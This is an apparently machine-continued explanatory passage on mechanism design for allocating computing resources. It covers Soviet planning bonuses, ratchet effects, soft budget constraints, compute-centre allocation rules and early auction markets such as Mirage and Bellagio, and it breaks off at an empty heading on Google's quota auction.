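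Let the tentative target be 90 units with a bonus of 36 credits, and let each unit of target be worth 0.4 credits. Each unit above the target adds 0.2, and each unit below it costs 0.8. A manager who can make exactly 100 units then faces these choices:

| Target she chooses | Planned bonus | Adjustment | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | +4 | 36 |
| 100 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 120 | 48 | −16 | 32 |

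She earns 0.4 credits for each unit she promises and delivers, and 0.2 for each unit she delivers without promising it. She loses 0.4 overall for each unit she promises but fails to deliver. Honesty is best whenever the rate for promised units lies between the rate for unpromised units and the penalty rate. Soviet guidelines required the penalty rate to be at least 30% higher than the rate for promised units, and the rate for unpromised units to be at least 30% lower.

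Most managers can't predict their output exactly. Raising the target by one unit gains the manager 0.2 credits if she meets the higher target and loses her 0.4 if she doesn't, so she benefits on average only if her chance of meeting it is above two in three. She therefore reports the 33rd percentile of her possible output, the level she expects to exceed two times out of three. If anything from 70 to 130 units is equally likely, she chooses 90. Planners who know the rates can read that figure as a 33rd percentile, and can get a different percentile by changing the rates. With a penalty of 0.6 instead of 0.8, she would report the median, 100. A manager who dislikes risk will choose a lower target.

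The reform left two ways to gain by lying. If the manager gets the planners to lower the tentative target from 90 to 80 without reducing the bonus attached to it, she earns 4 credits more whatever target she then chooses. She can also still gain by overstating the inputs she needs. Weitzman assumed that the enterprise's inputs were fixed, but if extra steel lets her make ten more units, her bonus rises by 4 credits and the steel costs her nothing.

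### A reservation contract for compute

Weitzman suggested using the same formula for government contractors, who would forecast their costs instead of their output. A unit's need for compute is also a cost, so a centre can use the Soviet bonus formula to set prices for compute. Suppose it charges 1 credit for each hour a unit reserves, refunds 0.5 for each reserved hour the unit doesn't use, and charges 2 for each hour beyond the reservation.

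| Hours reserved | Cost if the unit needs exactly 1,000 | Average cost if any need from 600 to 1,200 is equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1,200 | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,200 | 1,100 | 1,050 |

Reserving one more hour saves the unit 1 credit if it needs the hour and costs it 0.5 if it doesn't. The unit should therefore keep adding hours as long as the chance of needing the next one is at least one in three, which means reserving up to the 67th percentile of its need, or 1,000 hours in the last column. A shop faces the same choice when it orders stock before it knows how much it will sell. *The U.S. Versus the Soviet Incentive Models* (Hildebrandt, 1976) treated the Soviet bonus as an example of this classical inventory problem.

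The centre learns little from a padded walltime because users add margins of different sizes for different reasons. Under a reservation contract, units that want to minimize their costs all report the same percentile, so the centre can compare and combine their figures. If it wants figures that units will exceed only one time in ten, it can raise the refund to about 0.89.

The rates should also reflect what the hours are worth to the centre. Weitzman argued that planners should set the three rates in proportion to the value of a promised unit, the value of an unexpected one and the cost of an unexpected shortfall. For compute, a refund of 0.5 is right if an hour freed at the last minute is worth half as much to the centre as one it could plan around. An overrun charge of 2 is right if an extra hour costs twice as much to provide at short notice as in advance. Weitzman found no evidence that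 Soviet planners had analysed their rates this way.

A team may also be able to avoid the overrun charge by stopping a training run early when it needs more time than expected. Suppose stopping costs the team 1.5 credits for each hour it goes without. The team will then stop the run instead of paying 2 credits an hour, and it will reserve only the median of its need, which is 900 hours in the example. A centre that mistakes this figure for the 67th percentile will underestimate what the team could use.

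Like any charge, the contract also doesn't show whether the work is worth doing. A unit whose experiment takes 1,000 hours will reserve 1,000 hours whether the experiment is important or pointless.

### When the forecast decides who gets the chips

*Soviet Success Indicators and Evaluation of Divisional Management* (Loeb and Magat, 1978) compares the Soviet bonus with Groves's payments, which charge a unit for what its report costs the other units. The difference matters when the centre uses forecasts to allocate resources as well as to plan.

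Suppose the centre has one block of chips to give to unit A or unit B. Without the block, each produces 100 units of output. With it, A would produce 130 and B 120. The centre gives the block to the unit with the higher forecast and pays the Soviet bonus. If both are honest, A gets the block and B's manager earns 40 credits. If B's manager instead forecasts 131, B gets the block and produces 120 units. He earns 52.4 credits for the target and loses 8.8 for missing it, for a total of 43.6. The organization loses 10 units of output.

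Under Groves's payments, B would gain 20 units of output but have to give up the 30 that A loses, so its manager would report honestly. The reservation contract avoids the problem by making a unit pay for any hours it wins by exaggerating. But this works only if the centre can supply every hour that units reserve at the price it has set. Otherwise, the centre still needs a clearing price or a rule for choosing between units.

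### How much of the bonus a rising target takes back

These calculations treat each year separately. Soviet planners tended to use this year's output as the starting point for next year's target, which Weitzman called the "ratchet principle". A manager who exceeds her target by a wide margin earns a bonus now but faces a harder target later. This weakens her incentive to exceed the target, which is called the *ratchet effect*. The same effect arises in compute budgets when low use now leads to a smaller budget later.

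Weitzman (1980) returned to the problem in *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives*. A simple version shows how large the loss can be. Suppose that each year the planners move the target a fraction *k* of the way toward that year's output. If the manager makes one extra unit this year, next year's target is higher by *k*. The target after that is higher by *k*(1 − *k*), because her output next year exceeds the raised target by less. The third is higher by *k*(1 − *k*)², and so on.

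These increases add up to exactly one unit. The manager therefore receives the bonus for her extra unit now and loses the same amount over the following years, so she gains only from the delay. If she discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, the later losses are worth *k*/(*r* + *k*) of the bonus today. She keeps the rest:

effective bonus = stated bonus × *r*/(*r* + *k*)

If half of any excess is added to the next target and the discount rate is 10%, she keeps one sixth of the bonus, so a stated bonus of 0.2 credits per unit is worth about 0.03. Raising the target more gradually helps, but she still loses half the bonus when a tenth of the excess is added each time, because each increase lasts longer.

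Waiting longer between revisions works better. A discount rate of 10% a year compounds to about 61% over five years. If the planners revise the target only once every five years and *k* is still one half, the manager keeps 55% of the bonus. Under the Soviet reform, planners were supposed to do roughly this by fixing each year's tentative targets and rates at the start of a five-year plan. Weitzman thought in 1976 that this made the problem much less severe but did not remove it.

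### A planner who cannot promise

A five-year promise helps only if managers believe it. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) modelled a planner who can't commit to anything beyond the current period. A firm is either productive or unproductive, and only the firm knows which. In each of two periods, the planner sets a bonus per unit of output and a fixed payment, which can be a fee charged to the firm. The planner sets the second period's terms after seeing the firm's first-period output.

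In an example that fits the model, a unit of output is worth 10 credits to the planner, after allowing for the cost of raising money for bonuses. Making *y* units takes effort worth *y*²/2 credits in an unproductive firm and *y*²/4 in a productive one. The planner pays 10 credits a unit, so an unproductive firm makes 10 units. The planner also charges a fee of 50 credits, the most an unproductive firm will accept.

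| What a productive firm does this year | Output | Profit this year | Fee next year | Profit next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals its productivity | 20 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Imitates an unproductive firm | 10 | 25 | 50 | 50 |

If the firm makes 20 units, the planner knows that it is productive and raises the fee to take all its profit. Hiding its productivity costs the firm 25 credits this year but preserves 50 next year, so it does better by hiding even if it values next year's credits 10% less. To persuade the firm to reveal its productivity, the planner would have to pay at least 13.4 credits a unit this year, although the output is worth only 10.

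The planner may therefore prefer to let the productive firm conceal its productivity. Freixas and colleagues found that it can also be best to set terms that an unproductive firm would reject. A productive firm that wanted to look unproductive would then have to produce nothing. These terms reveal whether the firm is productive, but they shut down an unproductive firm that would be worth running if there were only one period.

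The planner would always do at least as well by committing in advance, since it could commit to whatever it would have done anyway. Freixas and colleagues offer several reasons why planners don't: a successor may not feel bound by the promise, a detailed long-term plan takes a lot of work to write, and new information keeps arriving. A planner that commits can still change targets, and Holmstrom had shown that revising them by a rule announced in advance is generally better than leaving them fixed.

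A research team that finds a way to do its work with half the chips is in much the same position as the productive firm. If it reports the saving, the centre may permanently reassign the other half, leaving the team with no spare chips for its next idea. The team has more reason to report the saving if the centre lets it keep some of the freed chips for a year.

Time alone may not solve the problem. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study a firm and a worker whose relationship can last indefinitely, but the firm can commit only to short contracts. When both are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers a contract that both productive and unproductive workers accept, so it doesn't learn which kind it has.

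### What happened when organizations tried it

The evidence on the Soviet reform is thin. The new bonus was compulsory for every enterprise, but Weitzman cited sporadic reports that some had trouble understanding or using it. Planners were sometimes unsure how strictly to apply the formula when something unexpected happened. In the past, the authorities had adjusted bonus schemes to even out what enterprises received, which weakens the reward for a good forecast. Weitzman called the scheme a clever innovation but reserved judgment on how it would work.

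Later accounts are less favourable. Grigoriadis, in lecture slides for the Athens University of Economics and Business, states that the scheme failed in practice because planners raised the target in the next period. This is a teacher's summary, and we would need data on individual enterprises to tell how much of the failure came from this ratchet effect and how much from the confusion Weitzman described.

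In a laboratory experiment reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) had participants play firms and workers over several periods, with the workers' abilities hidden from the firms. They found substantial ratchet effects without competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated them, whether market conditions favoured firms or workers. This suggests that a unit will hide less of its ability if it can take its work elsewhere when the centre tightens its terms. Many units can't, because the organization requires them to use its own cluster.

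Evidence from companies is more encouraging and suggests that raising targets doesn't necessarily punish good performance. *The Ratchet Effect* uses annual surveys from 2011 to 2019 and finds strong evidence that companies raise managers' targets after good performance, but the managers considered their new targets easier than the old ones. Suppose a manager achieves 110 against a target of 100 and privately expects 120 next year. If the company raises the target to 105, she expects to beat it by 15, up from 10. This perceived easing was stronger where successful managers knew more about future performance and where the company's long-term promises were more credible.

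### Compute budgets that shrink after low use

Compute centres more often worry that projects use too little of their allocation. DiRAC, the British physics and astronomy facility, regards 85–90% utilization as an economic necessity, according to Zachariadis and colleagues. Its unused credits expire every quarter, and it reviews projects whose use falls below a set threshold.

Alastair Basden, of DiRAC and Durham University, told users that the review of a project below its threshold would start with an email from him, and that it was in their interest to reply even if they had no valid reason for the shortfall. A project that goes two consecutive quarters without a valid reason is referred to the committee that allocates time, and this can affect future awards.

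Expiry and smaller future awards have different effects. Expiry mainly gives projects a reason to use up leftover hours at the end of a quarter. EMSL's *Lack of Use* describes a mild form of the rule at an American environmental science laboratory. Unused hours expire in blocks, but expiry never leaves a project with less than it would have had if it had used its hours evenly. A project with 800,000 hours for the year that uses only 50,000 in the first quarter keeps at least 600,000 for the other three.

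If low use also reduces future awards, the project has a reason to use up hours even when that is inconvenient. Suppose a centre reduces each quarter's budget by half of the previous quarter's unused hours, and a project discounts the future by 2.5% a quarter. By the same arithmetic as for the Soviet bonus, each extra hour the project uses now preserves future hours worth *k*/(*r* + *k*), or about 95% of an hour today. A project that expects a busy spring will keep its chips running through a quiet winter, and the centre's usage figures will overstate what the project needed.

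Some American centres compare each project's use with its own forecast instead of assuming steady use. *Resource Allocation Reductions*, which sets out the rules at the US energy laboratory NLR, gives the example of a project that requests 100,000 units of computing time for the year, with 10,000 in the first quarter and 30,000 in each of the next two. It uses 9,000, 20,000 and 25,000 in those quarters, so its cumulative use is 90%, 72.5% and 77% of its forecast, and it loses nothing. A second project with the same total and the same use, but a less accurate forecast, loses part of its allocation.

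This rewards a project for thinking about when it will need the machine, but it also rewards lying about the timing. A project that isn't sure what it needs can forecast that most of its use will come in the last quarter, which protects its hours from cuts for most of the year. The centre then has little time left to give the unused hours to anyone else.

The cuts do address a real mismatch between awards and use. According to *Allocation Reductions*, published by NERSC, a large US Department of Energy computing centre, 7.3% of its projects had used at least 90% of their initial awards by 1 April 2024, less than eleven weeks into the allocation year, while only 27% were on pace to use that much by the end of the year. By 1 October the figures were 23.9% and 39.7%. NERSC returns the hours it removes to the programme that awarded them, whose managers can reassign them. A project that loses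 hours can ask for more later, and, according to NERSC's schedule for 2024, one that runs out can still use an overrun queue. Both provisions make it less risky for a project to leave hours unused.

A centre could go further and judge projects by the accuracy of their forecasts, however much compute they used. But a unit that forecast 1,000 hours and needs only 800 could waste the other 200 to look accurate. Under the reservation contract, it would lose 100 credits in refunds by wasting them, so it would return them unless it feared a smaller budget next quarter.

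## What happens to prices and quotas when overspending is forgiven?

A centre discourages saving if it cuts a unit's budget after low use. It makes the opposite mistake if it gives more money to units that have overspent, as Uber did after its staff used up a year's AI budget in four months. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term *soft budget constraint* for a spending limit that a unit expects to be relaxed if it overspends.

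Kornai (1986), in *The Soft Budget Constraint*, measured a budget's softness by how likely the spender thinks it is that somebody else will cover the excess. A centre that has rescued most of its recent overspenders therefore has soft budgets, whatever limits it announces. Kornai's examples of such help include subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit. On a cluster, it might be extra hours or a waived bill.

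Kornai developed the idea by studying socialist economies, where state firms faced no threat of bankruptcy. Managers everywhere want to expand, but in other economies the fear of a ruinous investment holds them back. A manager who expects the state to cover any loss asks for every project that offers her some benefit. Kornai called this *investment hunger*. Since cost doesn't deter these managers, only a refusal from above can limit demand.

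### Why a sensible centre pays for the rescue

Most early explanations of these rescues were political, for example that a government wanted to avoid unemployment. *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies* (Dewatripont and Maskin, 1995) showed that a funder who cares only about returns would often make the same rescues.

Suppose a training project uses 1 million GPU-hours and then stalls. Another 1 million would complete it, and the result would be worth the same as 1.5 million hours of other work. Over the whole project, the organization would lose the equivalent of 0.5 million hours. But once the first million hours have been used, the centre gains the equivalent of 0.5 million by granting the second million.

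Suppose ten units have one idea each. Six ideas take 1 million hours and are worth 1.4 million. The other four will stall, and only the units behind them know this in advance. These four units value a completed project at 0.2 million hours, for the experience and reputation it brings, and lose 0.1 million in wasted effort if the centre stops the project halfway.

| What the centre does with stalled projects | Projects proposed | Total gain (millions of hours) |
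|---|---|---|
| Completes them | 10 | 0.4 |
| Refuses, as units expected | 6 | 2.4 |
| Refuses, but units expected a rescue | 10 | −1.6 |

The centre wants units to believe that it will refuse to rescue them. If they don't believe it, refusing gives the worst result in the table, so the centre gives in. A unit with a slow project gains from proposing it whenever it thinks the chance of a rescue is above one in three, so refusing half the time won't deter it.

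A centre that gives weight to its units' own benefits has softer budgets. Suppose completing a project were worth only 0.9 million hours to the organization and another 0.2 million to the unit running it. A centre that counted only the organization's return would stop the project, while one that also counted the unit's benefit would grant the hours to finish it.

The threat of stopping a project also fails to deter a unit that gains from starting it, for instance because its researchers can publish what they learned from a failed run. Such a unit will propose slow projects whether the centre would stop them or complete them. The centre then does better to complete them, since it loses 0.5 million hours on each project it completes and 1 million on each it stops.

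### Charges, credits and hurdle rates

A unit that expects the centre to cover half its bill acts as if every price were half as high. In the earlier example, units A and B shared 100 chips at a clearing price of 5.33 credits. The table shows what happens when one or both expect this help.

| Expected help | Clearing price | A receives | B receives | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.33 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 713 |
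| Half of A's bill | 6.40 | 68 | 32 | 679 |
| Half of both bills | 10.67 | 46.7 | 53.3 | 713 |
| All of A's bill | 8.00 | 100 | 0 | 500 |

In the second row, A takes 21 chips from B, and B pays a fifth more for each chip it keeps. A also responds less to prices. It gives up 10 chips for each one-credit price increase when it pays its whole bill, but only 5 when it expects to pay half. Kornai likewise argued that soft budget constraints weaken firms' response to prices.

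If both units expect the same help, the allocation is still right but the price is too high. A chip is priced at 10.67 credits when one more is worth only 5.33, so the centre may buy hardware that costs more than it yields. If both expect the centre to cover everything, they want 260 chips at any price, so no clearing price exists.

Auctions that use credits have the same weakness when a unit that runs out of credits can get more. A unit that expects a top-up bids like A in the second row, and units that manage their credits carefully lose chips to it.

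The effect depends on how the centre helps. If it gives A a fixed grant after a bad year, regardless of how many chips A used, an extra chip still costs A the same, so A's demand doesn't change. *The Kornai effect and soft budget constraints* (1995) derives conditions under which soft budgets raise a firm's demand for inputs, including cases where the subsidy rate is random.

Hurdle rates fail in a different way. At the start, the unit can describe its slow project as a quick one that takes 1 million hours and yields 1.5 million, a return of 50%. When the project stalls, the request for another million hours also has a projected return of 50%. The project clears a 25% hurdle twice but loses a quarter of the hours spent on it. A hurdle above 50% would stop the second request, but it would also reject the six good projects, which return 40%.

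The unit in this example gets its project approved by understating what it needs. A unit can also gain by understating its needs under the reservation contract, which charges extra for hours beyond the reservation. If the unit thinks the centre will probably waive the extra charge, it does best to reserve nothing and run all its work as an overrun. A centre that looks only for inflated requests would miss both cases.

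Quotas can become soft too. Suppose a unit has a quota of 100 hours, 60 hours of essential work and 60 hours of optional work. With a firm quota, it does the essential work first and drops a third of the optional work. If it expects an extension, it can do all the optional work first and then ask for 20 more hours to finish the essential work. The centre will find that request hard to refuse, and the unit ends up with 120 hours.

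Forgiving overspending affects fair-share schedulers less, because a unit's share doesn't depend on a budget that can run out. But a centre that raises the weight of any team that misses a deadline makes the shares less binding too.

### Evidence from economies and organizations

Maskin (1996) wrote that soft budgets were widespread in Eastern Europe's centralized economies and much rarer in the more decentralized West. This pattern fits the theory he developed with Dewatripont, but it doesn't isolate the effect of centralized funding. The socialist countries were also committed in principle to full employment and equality, which gave them another reason to keep failing firms open.

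The idea has since spread well beyond those economies. In *The Soft Budget Constraint*, an introduction to a volume of his collected works, Kornai (2014) objected to limiting it to the rescue of loss-making socialist firms. *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) proposes a definition that also covers market economies, classifies the causes and consequences, and compares the theory with other commitment problems. The survey explains the mechanisms that can produce soft budgets, but doesn't measure how much a computing centre's own rescues cost.

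The evidence from inside companies is indirect. In the survey by Hoang and colleagues, companies with severe conflicts of interest were more likely to limit a division's investment to the cash it generated. A division under that limit can't count on headquarters for more, so companies may be using the limit to harden budgets where they trust managers least. But the survey didn't cover how often headquarters made exceptions, or whether the limit led divisions to propose fewer bad projects.

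Supercomputing centres also relax their limits, as NERSC does with its overrun queue. Such a queue only partly softens the budget if users have to wait longer in it. NERSC's usage figures don't show whether projects start more work because they expect extra hours. To find out, a centre could tell a randomly chosen half of its projects that it will grant them no supplements that year, then compare what the two halves start and finish.

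### Making a refusal believable

Refusing more compute is easiest before a project has used much. In the example, a slow project takes 2 million hours and completing it is worth 1.5 million, so the centre gains by stopping it while more than 1.5 million hours of work remain. It should review the project before the unit has used 500,000 hours. At 400,000, finishing would take another 1.6 million, so a refusal is credible because stopping is in the centre's own interest.

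This works only if the review can detect a slow project that early. Units also have a reason to do the easy part first so the early results look good. Every review interrupts the six good projects as well as the four slow ones.

Dewatripont and Maskin focus on a different remedy, giving control of the later funds to someone other than the original funder. Suppose a completed run is worth 4 million hours of compute if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The committee that funded the first stage can raise the chance of success by lending engineers. Reaching a 75% chance takes engineering time worth 1.5 million hours of compute, which leaves the 1.5 million of net value in the example. A second committee controls the other million hours. It can't see how much help the first committee gives, and it wants to get its million back on average.

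| Chance of success the second committee expects | Repayment it demands if the run succeeds | Left for the first committee | Chance the first committee then aims for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1.33 | 2.67 | 50% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 | 37.5% |
| 37.5% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 25% |
| 25% | 4.00 | 0 | 0% |

(The example assumes that the effort the first committee spends on helping, measured in millions of hours, is 8/3 times the square of the chance of success.) The more the first committee has to share, the less it helps, so the second committee demands a larger share. They can't agree on any terms, and the project stops. A unit that foresees this won't propose a slow project.

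The remedy depends on the two funders being separate. Dewatripont and Maskin assumed they were rival banks that don't share information. Two committees in the same company may share information easily, and a chief executive can order the second to hand over its hours. Dewatripont and Maskin also mention, more simply, that splitting control might help because a rescue is harder to arrange when more people have to agree to it.

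In their view, soft budgets arise in a centralized economy because the centre is too liquid. It can print money, for example. A computing centre that keeps no spare chips can't easily rescue a unit that overspends, but its units then have more reason to pad their requests as insurance.

A scheduler can enforce a limit automatically, as many academic clusters do when a job reaches its walltime, so nobody has to refuse in person. But if the program has saved its state, the unit can ask to resume the next day, and the centre faces the same choice as before. To make the limit hold, the centre would need to bar the project from returning for some months, and it would then lose runs that were nearly finished. For example, stopping a good project at 1 million hours when it needs another 20,000 loses a result worth 1.4 million.

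The centre can also publish refusals so that other units learn from them. By refusing one stalled project, the centre gives up 0.5 million hours, the net value of completing it, but it saves the same amount for each slow project that a unit then decides not to propose. A refusal is therefore worthwhile if it deters more than one such project, which is more likely in an organization with 300 projects than in one with five. However, published refusals may also deter units from proposing good but risky projects.

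*Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* (Guriev, 2018) argues that officials who supervise failing state firms prefer to keep them running and gamble on a recovery, because privatizing the firms would mean admitting their own failure. An executive who approved a training project may be reluctant to stop it for the same reason, so somebody else should review it.

The centre could even compensate units for withdrawing. A unit that values completing its slow project at 0.2 million hours would accept an offer of 0.25 million, which is less than the 0.5 million the centre would lose on the project. Units with good projects would refuse if they valued completion at more than 0.25 million. But Dewatripont and Maskin warn that the offer would also attract people with hopeless ideas, who would take it before the centre could detect them.

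### When a rescue is the right decision

Some of the best projects are slow. Suppose the six capable units in the example could each choose a more ambitious project that takes 2 million hours and is worth 3 million. After the first million hours, the centre can't tell it from one of the four poor projects. If the centre completes everything, it gains 6 million on the ambitious projects and loses 2 million on the poor ones, for a net gain of 4 million. If it refuses all extensions, the capable units choose their quick projects and the net gain is 2.4 million. With these numbers, completing everything is better when more than about 45% of units are capable.

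An organization can get stuck with the worse policy. If the committee that controls later hours believes that projects asking for more time are nearly always poor, it refuses them. Capable units then choose quick projects, so the remaining requests do come from poor ones. Dewatripont and Maskin show that this pattern can persist even if almost every unit is capable. They suggested that it might help explain why American and British companies, which relied less on large banks, seemed more focused on the short term than German and Japanese ones.

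Units may also overspend because they didn't know what they would need. Suppose a project worth 1.5 million hours has an 80% chance of taking 1 million and a 20% chance of taking 2 million, and the unit can't tell which. If the centre completes it either way, the average gain is 0.3 million. If the centre never grants an extension, the average gain is only 0.2 million. Refusing extensions doesn't deter any bad proposals here, because the unit wasn't hiding any information.

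The centre can't easily tell whether a unit failed to foresee an overrun or foresaw it and hid it, but it can complete the project and deduct some of the extra hours from the unit's next allocation. Suppose it deducts 250,000 hours. A unit that knew its project would stall gains 200,000 from completing it and loses 250,000 later, so it won't propose the project. A unit that didn't know loses only 50,000 on average and goes ahead. Dewatripont and Maskin's model has no such option because the borrower has no money of her own, but most units will want compute again next quarter.

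The centre still has to collect the debt. By next quarter, the unit may have an urgent project that needs those 250,000 hours, and its manager will ask the centre to forgive the debt.

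## What did the first markets for computer time show?

Since the 1960s, computer scientists have run auctions that use credits which can buy only compute. Most of these auctions were small or short-lived, but they show how people bid when they aren't spending real money.

Ivan Sutherland's market at Harvard University is the earliest market for computer time known to AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (*Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, 2008). In 1968 Sutherland described how users bid against one another for blocks of time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one person at a time. The price moved with demand, and the scheme could give more important projects better access. It also avoided the swings in use that often come with monthly budgets, such as a rush by users whose hours are about to expire. *Decentralized Markets versus Central Control* (2011) mentions a report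 that Sutherland's users learned to bid properly over time.

Other researchers proposed pricing schemes in the same years, but interest soon faded. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues gave three reasons in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems* (2005): the schemes were complicated for the benefit they brought, most users cooperated anyway, and a single organization usually controlled the machine. Researchers turned to better scheduling to keep machines busy.

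### Programs that bid for idle machines

Markets returned when offices filled with networked workstations that stood idle for much of the day. Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues (1992) built *Spawn* to sell this idle time to programs, which bid for it themselves. Each workstation auctioned its next slice of time, typically a minute. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, or nothing if it had no rival. A running program could keep the machine by paying the going price, but if it ran out of credits, it stopped and lost its work.

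A large program could split into subtasks and give each a share of its credits. The subtasks then bid for machines, so the program ran on more machines when prices were low and fewer when prices rose.

In one set of Spawn tests, copies of a simulation program ran for 20 to 30 minutes, competing for time on six workstations. Each received machine time roughly in proportion to its credits, although no central scheduler enforced this. The subtasks bid everything they had, so their bids reflected the credits they held rather than the value of the time to them. The credits worked much like the weights in a fair-share scheduler. The tests also involved no attempts to cheat, and Spawn had no protection against forged currency.

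### Mirage and the people who gamed it

As late as December 2004, the team behind another such system wrote in *Tycoon* that they knew of no working market for computing resources. That month, AuYoung and colleagues launched Mirage, an auction that allocated 148 wireless sensors in the ceiling of an Intel laboratory in Berkeley to researchers for experiments.

A researcher could offer 99 credits for any 64 sensors that measured temperature and humidity, for any four consecutive hours in the next day. Every hour, the auction ranked the bids by credits offered per sensor-hour (one sensor for one hour) and accepted, in that order, each bid that still fit. It tried ten variations of the ranking and kept the best result. Winners paid what they had bid.

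In the first six months, 18 research projects registered and submitted 322 bids. Individual users' bids per sensor-hour varied by up to four orders of magnitude. AuYoung and colleagues take this as a sign that some experiments mattered far more to their owners than others, so a scheduler that ignored these differences would lose a lot of value. They can't say how much, because users would have made different requests under a different allocation rule.

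Some of this variation was tactical, however. Bids were public at first, to help users judge the going rate. One user often bid 1 or 2 credits when nobody else was bidding, so those bids reflected the lack of rivals rather than the importance of the experiment. Other users kept revising their bids in response to rival bids, and could still be revising them when the auction closed. The team switched to sealed bids, which greatly reduced both habits.

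A third tactic was to request short blocks of time when the schedule was full. Users could reserve sensors up to 72 hours ahead, and before a conference deadline all 72 hours filled up. New time then became available only at the end of the 72-hour window, one hour at a time. Suppose one user needs four hours and another needs two. After two hours, the second user's request fits and the first user's doesn't, however much the first has offered. If the second user keeps bidding, the first may never get a turn. During busy periods, Mirage filled no requests longer than two hours.

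The team fixed this by extending the calendar to 104 hours while still requiring every reservation to start within 72. A 32-hour reservation, the longest allowed, could now start in the 72nd hour, which meant that long and short requests competed for the same openings.

The fourth tactic appeared after these repairs. In April 2005, user B bid for all 97 of the more capable sensors for 32 hours. User A wanted the same 97 for four hours and split their request into three bids.

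| Bid | Sensors | Hours | Credits offered | Credits per sensor-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's first | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| B's | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| A's second | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| A's third | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

A's first bid ranked highest and won 40 sensors. That left too few for B's bid, or for any other bid for all 97, so A got the remaining 57 for 6 credits. A paid 136 credits in total, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, although B had offered 0.51. To outrank B with a single bid for all 97 sensors, A would have had to offer more than about 199 credits.

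AuYoung and colleagues report no fix for this tactic and recommend strategy-proof methods for future systems. They had avoided Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments partly to keep the auction fast, and partly because the guarantee of honest bidding doesn't automatically hold when users bid repeatedly.

### An auction that hardly anyone used

The same team ran a second auction, Bellagio, on PlanetLab, a research network of more than 800 machines at over 400 sites. PlanetLab became badly overloaded before conference deadlines. A user could bid for ten machines at Princeton and ten at Berkeley for the same 32 hours. Each site started with 100 credits for every machine it had contributed, and a later rule also gave it the credits that winning bidders paid for its machines.

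Bellagio opened in February 2005 and attracted only 23 bids from 13 organizations before the team took it offline that summer. PlanetLab already gave users an equal share of each machine for free, and Bellagio sold only a larger share of the processor. On a machine with ten active users, a winner's share could rise from 10% to 25%. Many experiments were short of memory or disk bandwidth instead, so extra processor time did little for them.

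AuYoung and colleagues attribute Bellagio's lighter use to the free alternative rather than to the idea of a market. Mirage's heavier use supports this explanation, since its auction was the only way to get a sensor. A company that opens an auction while teams can still get chips by asking an executive should expect a result similar to Bellagio's.

Waiting for the next auction also discouraged people. About 10% of the bids in one two-month sample from Mirage came from users who couldn't wait the hour it might take. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, a 2007 report by several of the same researchers, proposes a *buy-it-now* option, which lets users skip the auction by paying more.

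Suppose a slot usually sells for 10 credits at auction, but a user can buy one immediately for 15. A job is worth 30 credits if it starts now and 22 if it waits. Its owner gains 15 by buying now and 12 by waiting, so she buys now. If the job were still worth 28 after waiting, she would gain 18 by waiting and leave the immediate slot for a more urgent job. The drawback is that the centre sells the slot before seeing the next round of bids, which might have included one for 25.

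### Why credits must be worth saving

As with Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, the centre learns little from bids in credits if units can easily get more credits or have no use for leftover ones. But credits can work almost as well as money when units can save them and bid many times. Suppose a block of chips is offered each month for 1 credit, and is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 10 to a unit. The unit has half as many credits as there are months. With one credit for two months, it should buy the first block only if that block is worth more than 5, the average value of the second. The block it buys is then worth 6.25 on average.

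If the unit could instead pay with money, at 5 per block, it would buy every block worth more than 5 to it. It would still buy one block on average over two months, but it could buy two if both were worth more than 5 and none if neither was. The blocks it bought would be worth 7.5 on average.

| Months | Credits | Average value with credits | Average value with money | Credits as a share of money |
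|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.25 | 7.5 | 83% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.2 | 15 | 88% |
| 10 | 5 | 34.8 | 37.5 | 93% |

Over a longer period, good and bad months even out, so the unit can treat each credit as worth about 5 whenever it bids. In a second-price auction, it would then bid the block's value divided by 5. The block may still go to a unit that values it less if some units have far more credits than they need.

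The value of a credit also depends on how much other units spend. If the centre issues 1,000 credits a month, sells 100 chips, and units spend everything, the price is 10 credits a chip. If the centre starts issuing 2,000 credits, the price rises to 20 and nobody gets more chips, but 100 saved credits now buy five chips instead of ten. A unit that expects inflation will spend early. Shneidman and colleagues note that just giving each new user starting credits can cause inflation.

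Hoarding has the opposite effect at first. If units save 400 of their combined 1,000 credits in each of January and February, the price falls to 6. If they then spend all their savings before a deadline in March, they spend 1,800 credits on the same 100 chips and the price rises to 18. A credit that would have bought a sixth of a chip in January buys an eighteenth in March. Saving therefore helps a unit only if its busy month differs from everyone else's.

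In Mirage, the *baseline* balance was 1,000 credits for most projects and 2,000 for two local users. The system returned all the credits that winners paid to the projects' accounts in fixed shares, which kept the total stable and rewarded projects that didn't use the system at busy times. For example, if there were ten equal projects and nine spent 5,000 credits in total in a week, the tenth would receive 500 credits even if it bought nothing.

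Many users of shared research systems are idle for long stretches, though, and would end up holding most of the credits. Heavy users would have almost none, even when the machines were unused. Mirage and Bellagio therefore had a *savings tax*. Every four hours, the system took 5% of whatever an account held above its baseline and shared it among all accounts. An exhausted account could recover half its balance within a few days and all of it in about a week.

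At that rate, savings above the baseline lose half their value in about 54 hours, not counting the small share of the tax that the saver gets back. A researcher could save for an experiment a few days away, but not for a deadline next month. By contrast, unused hours in Malenko's spending accounts grow over time, which rewards waiting. An AI team that needs one large training run every few months would want its savings to last much longer than Mirage allowed.

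### Google's auction for quota

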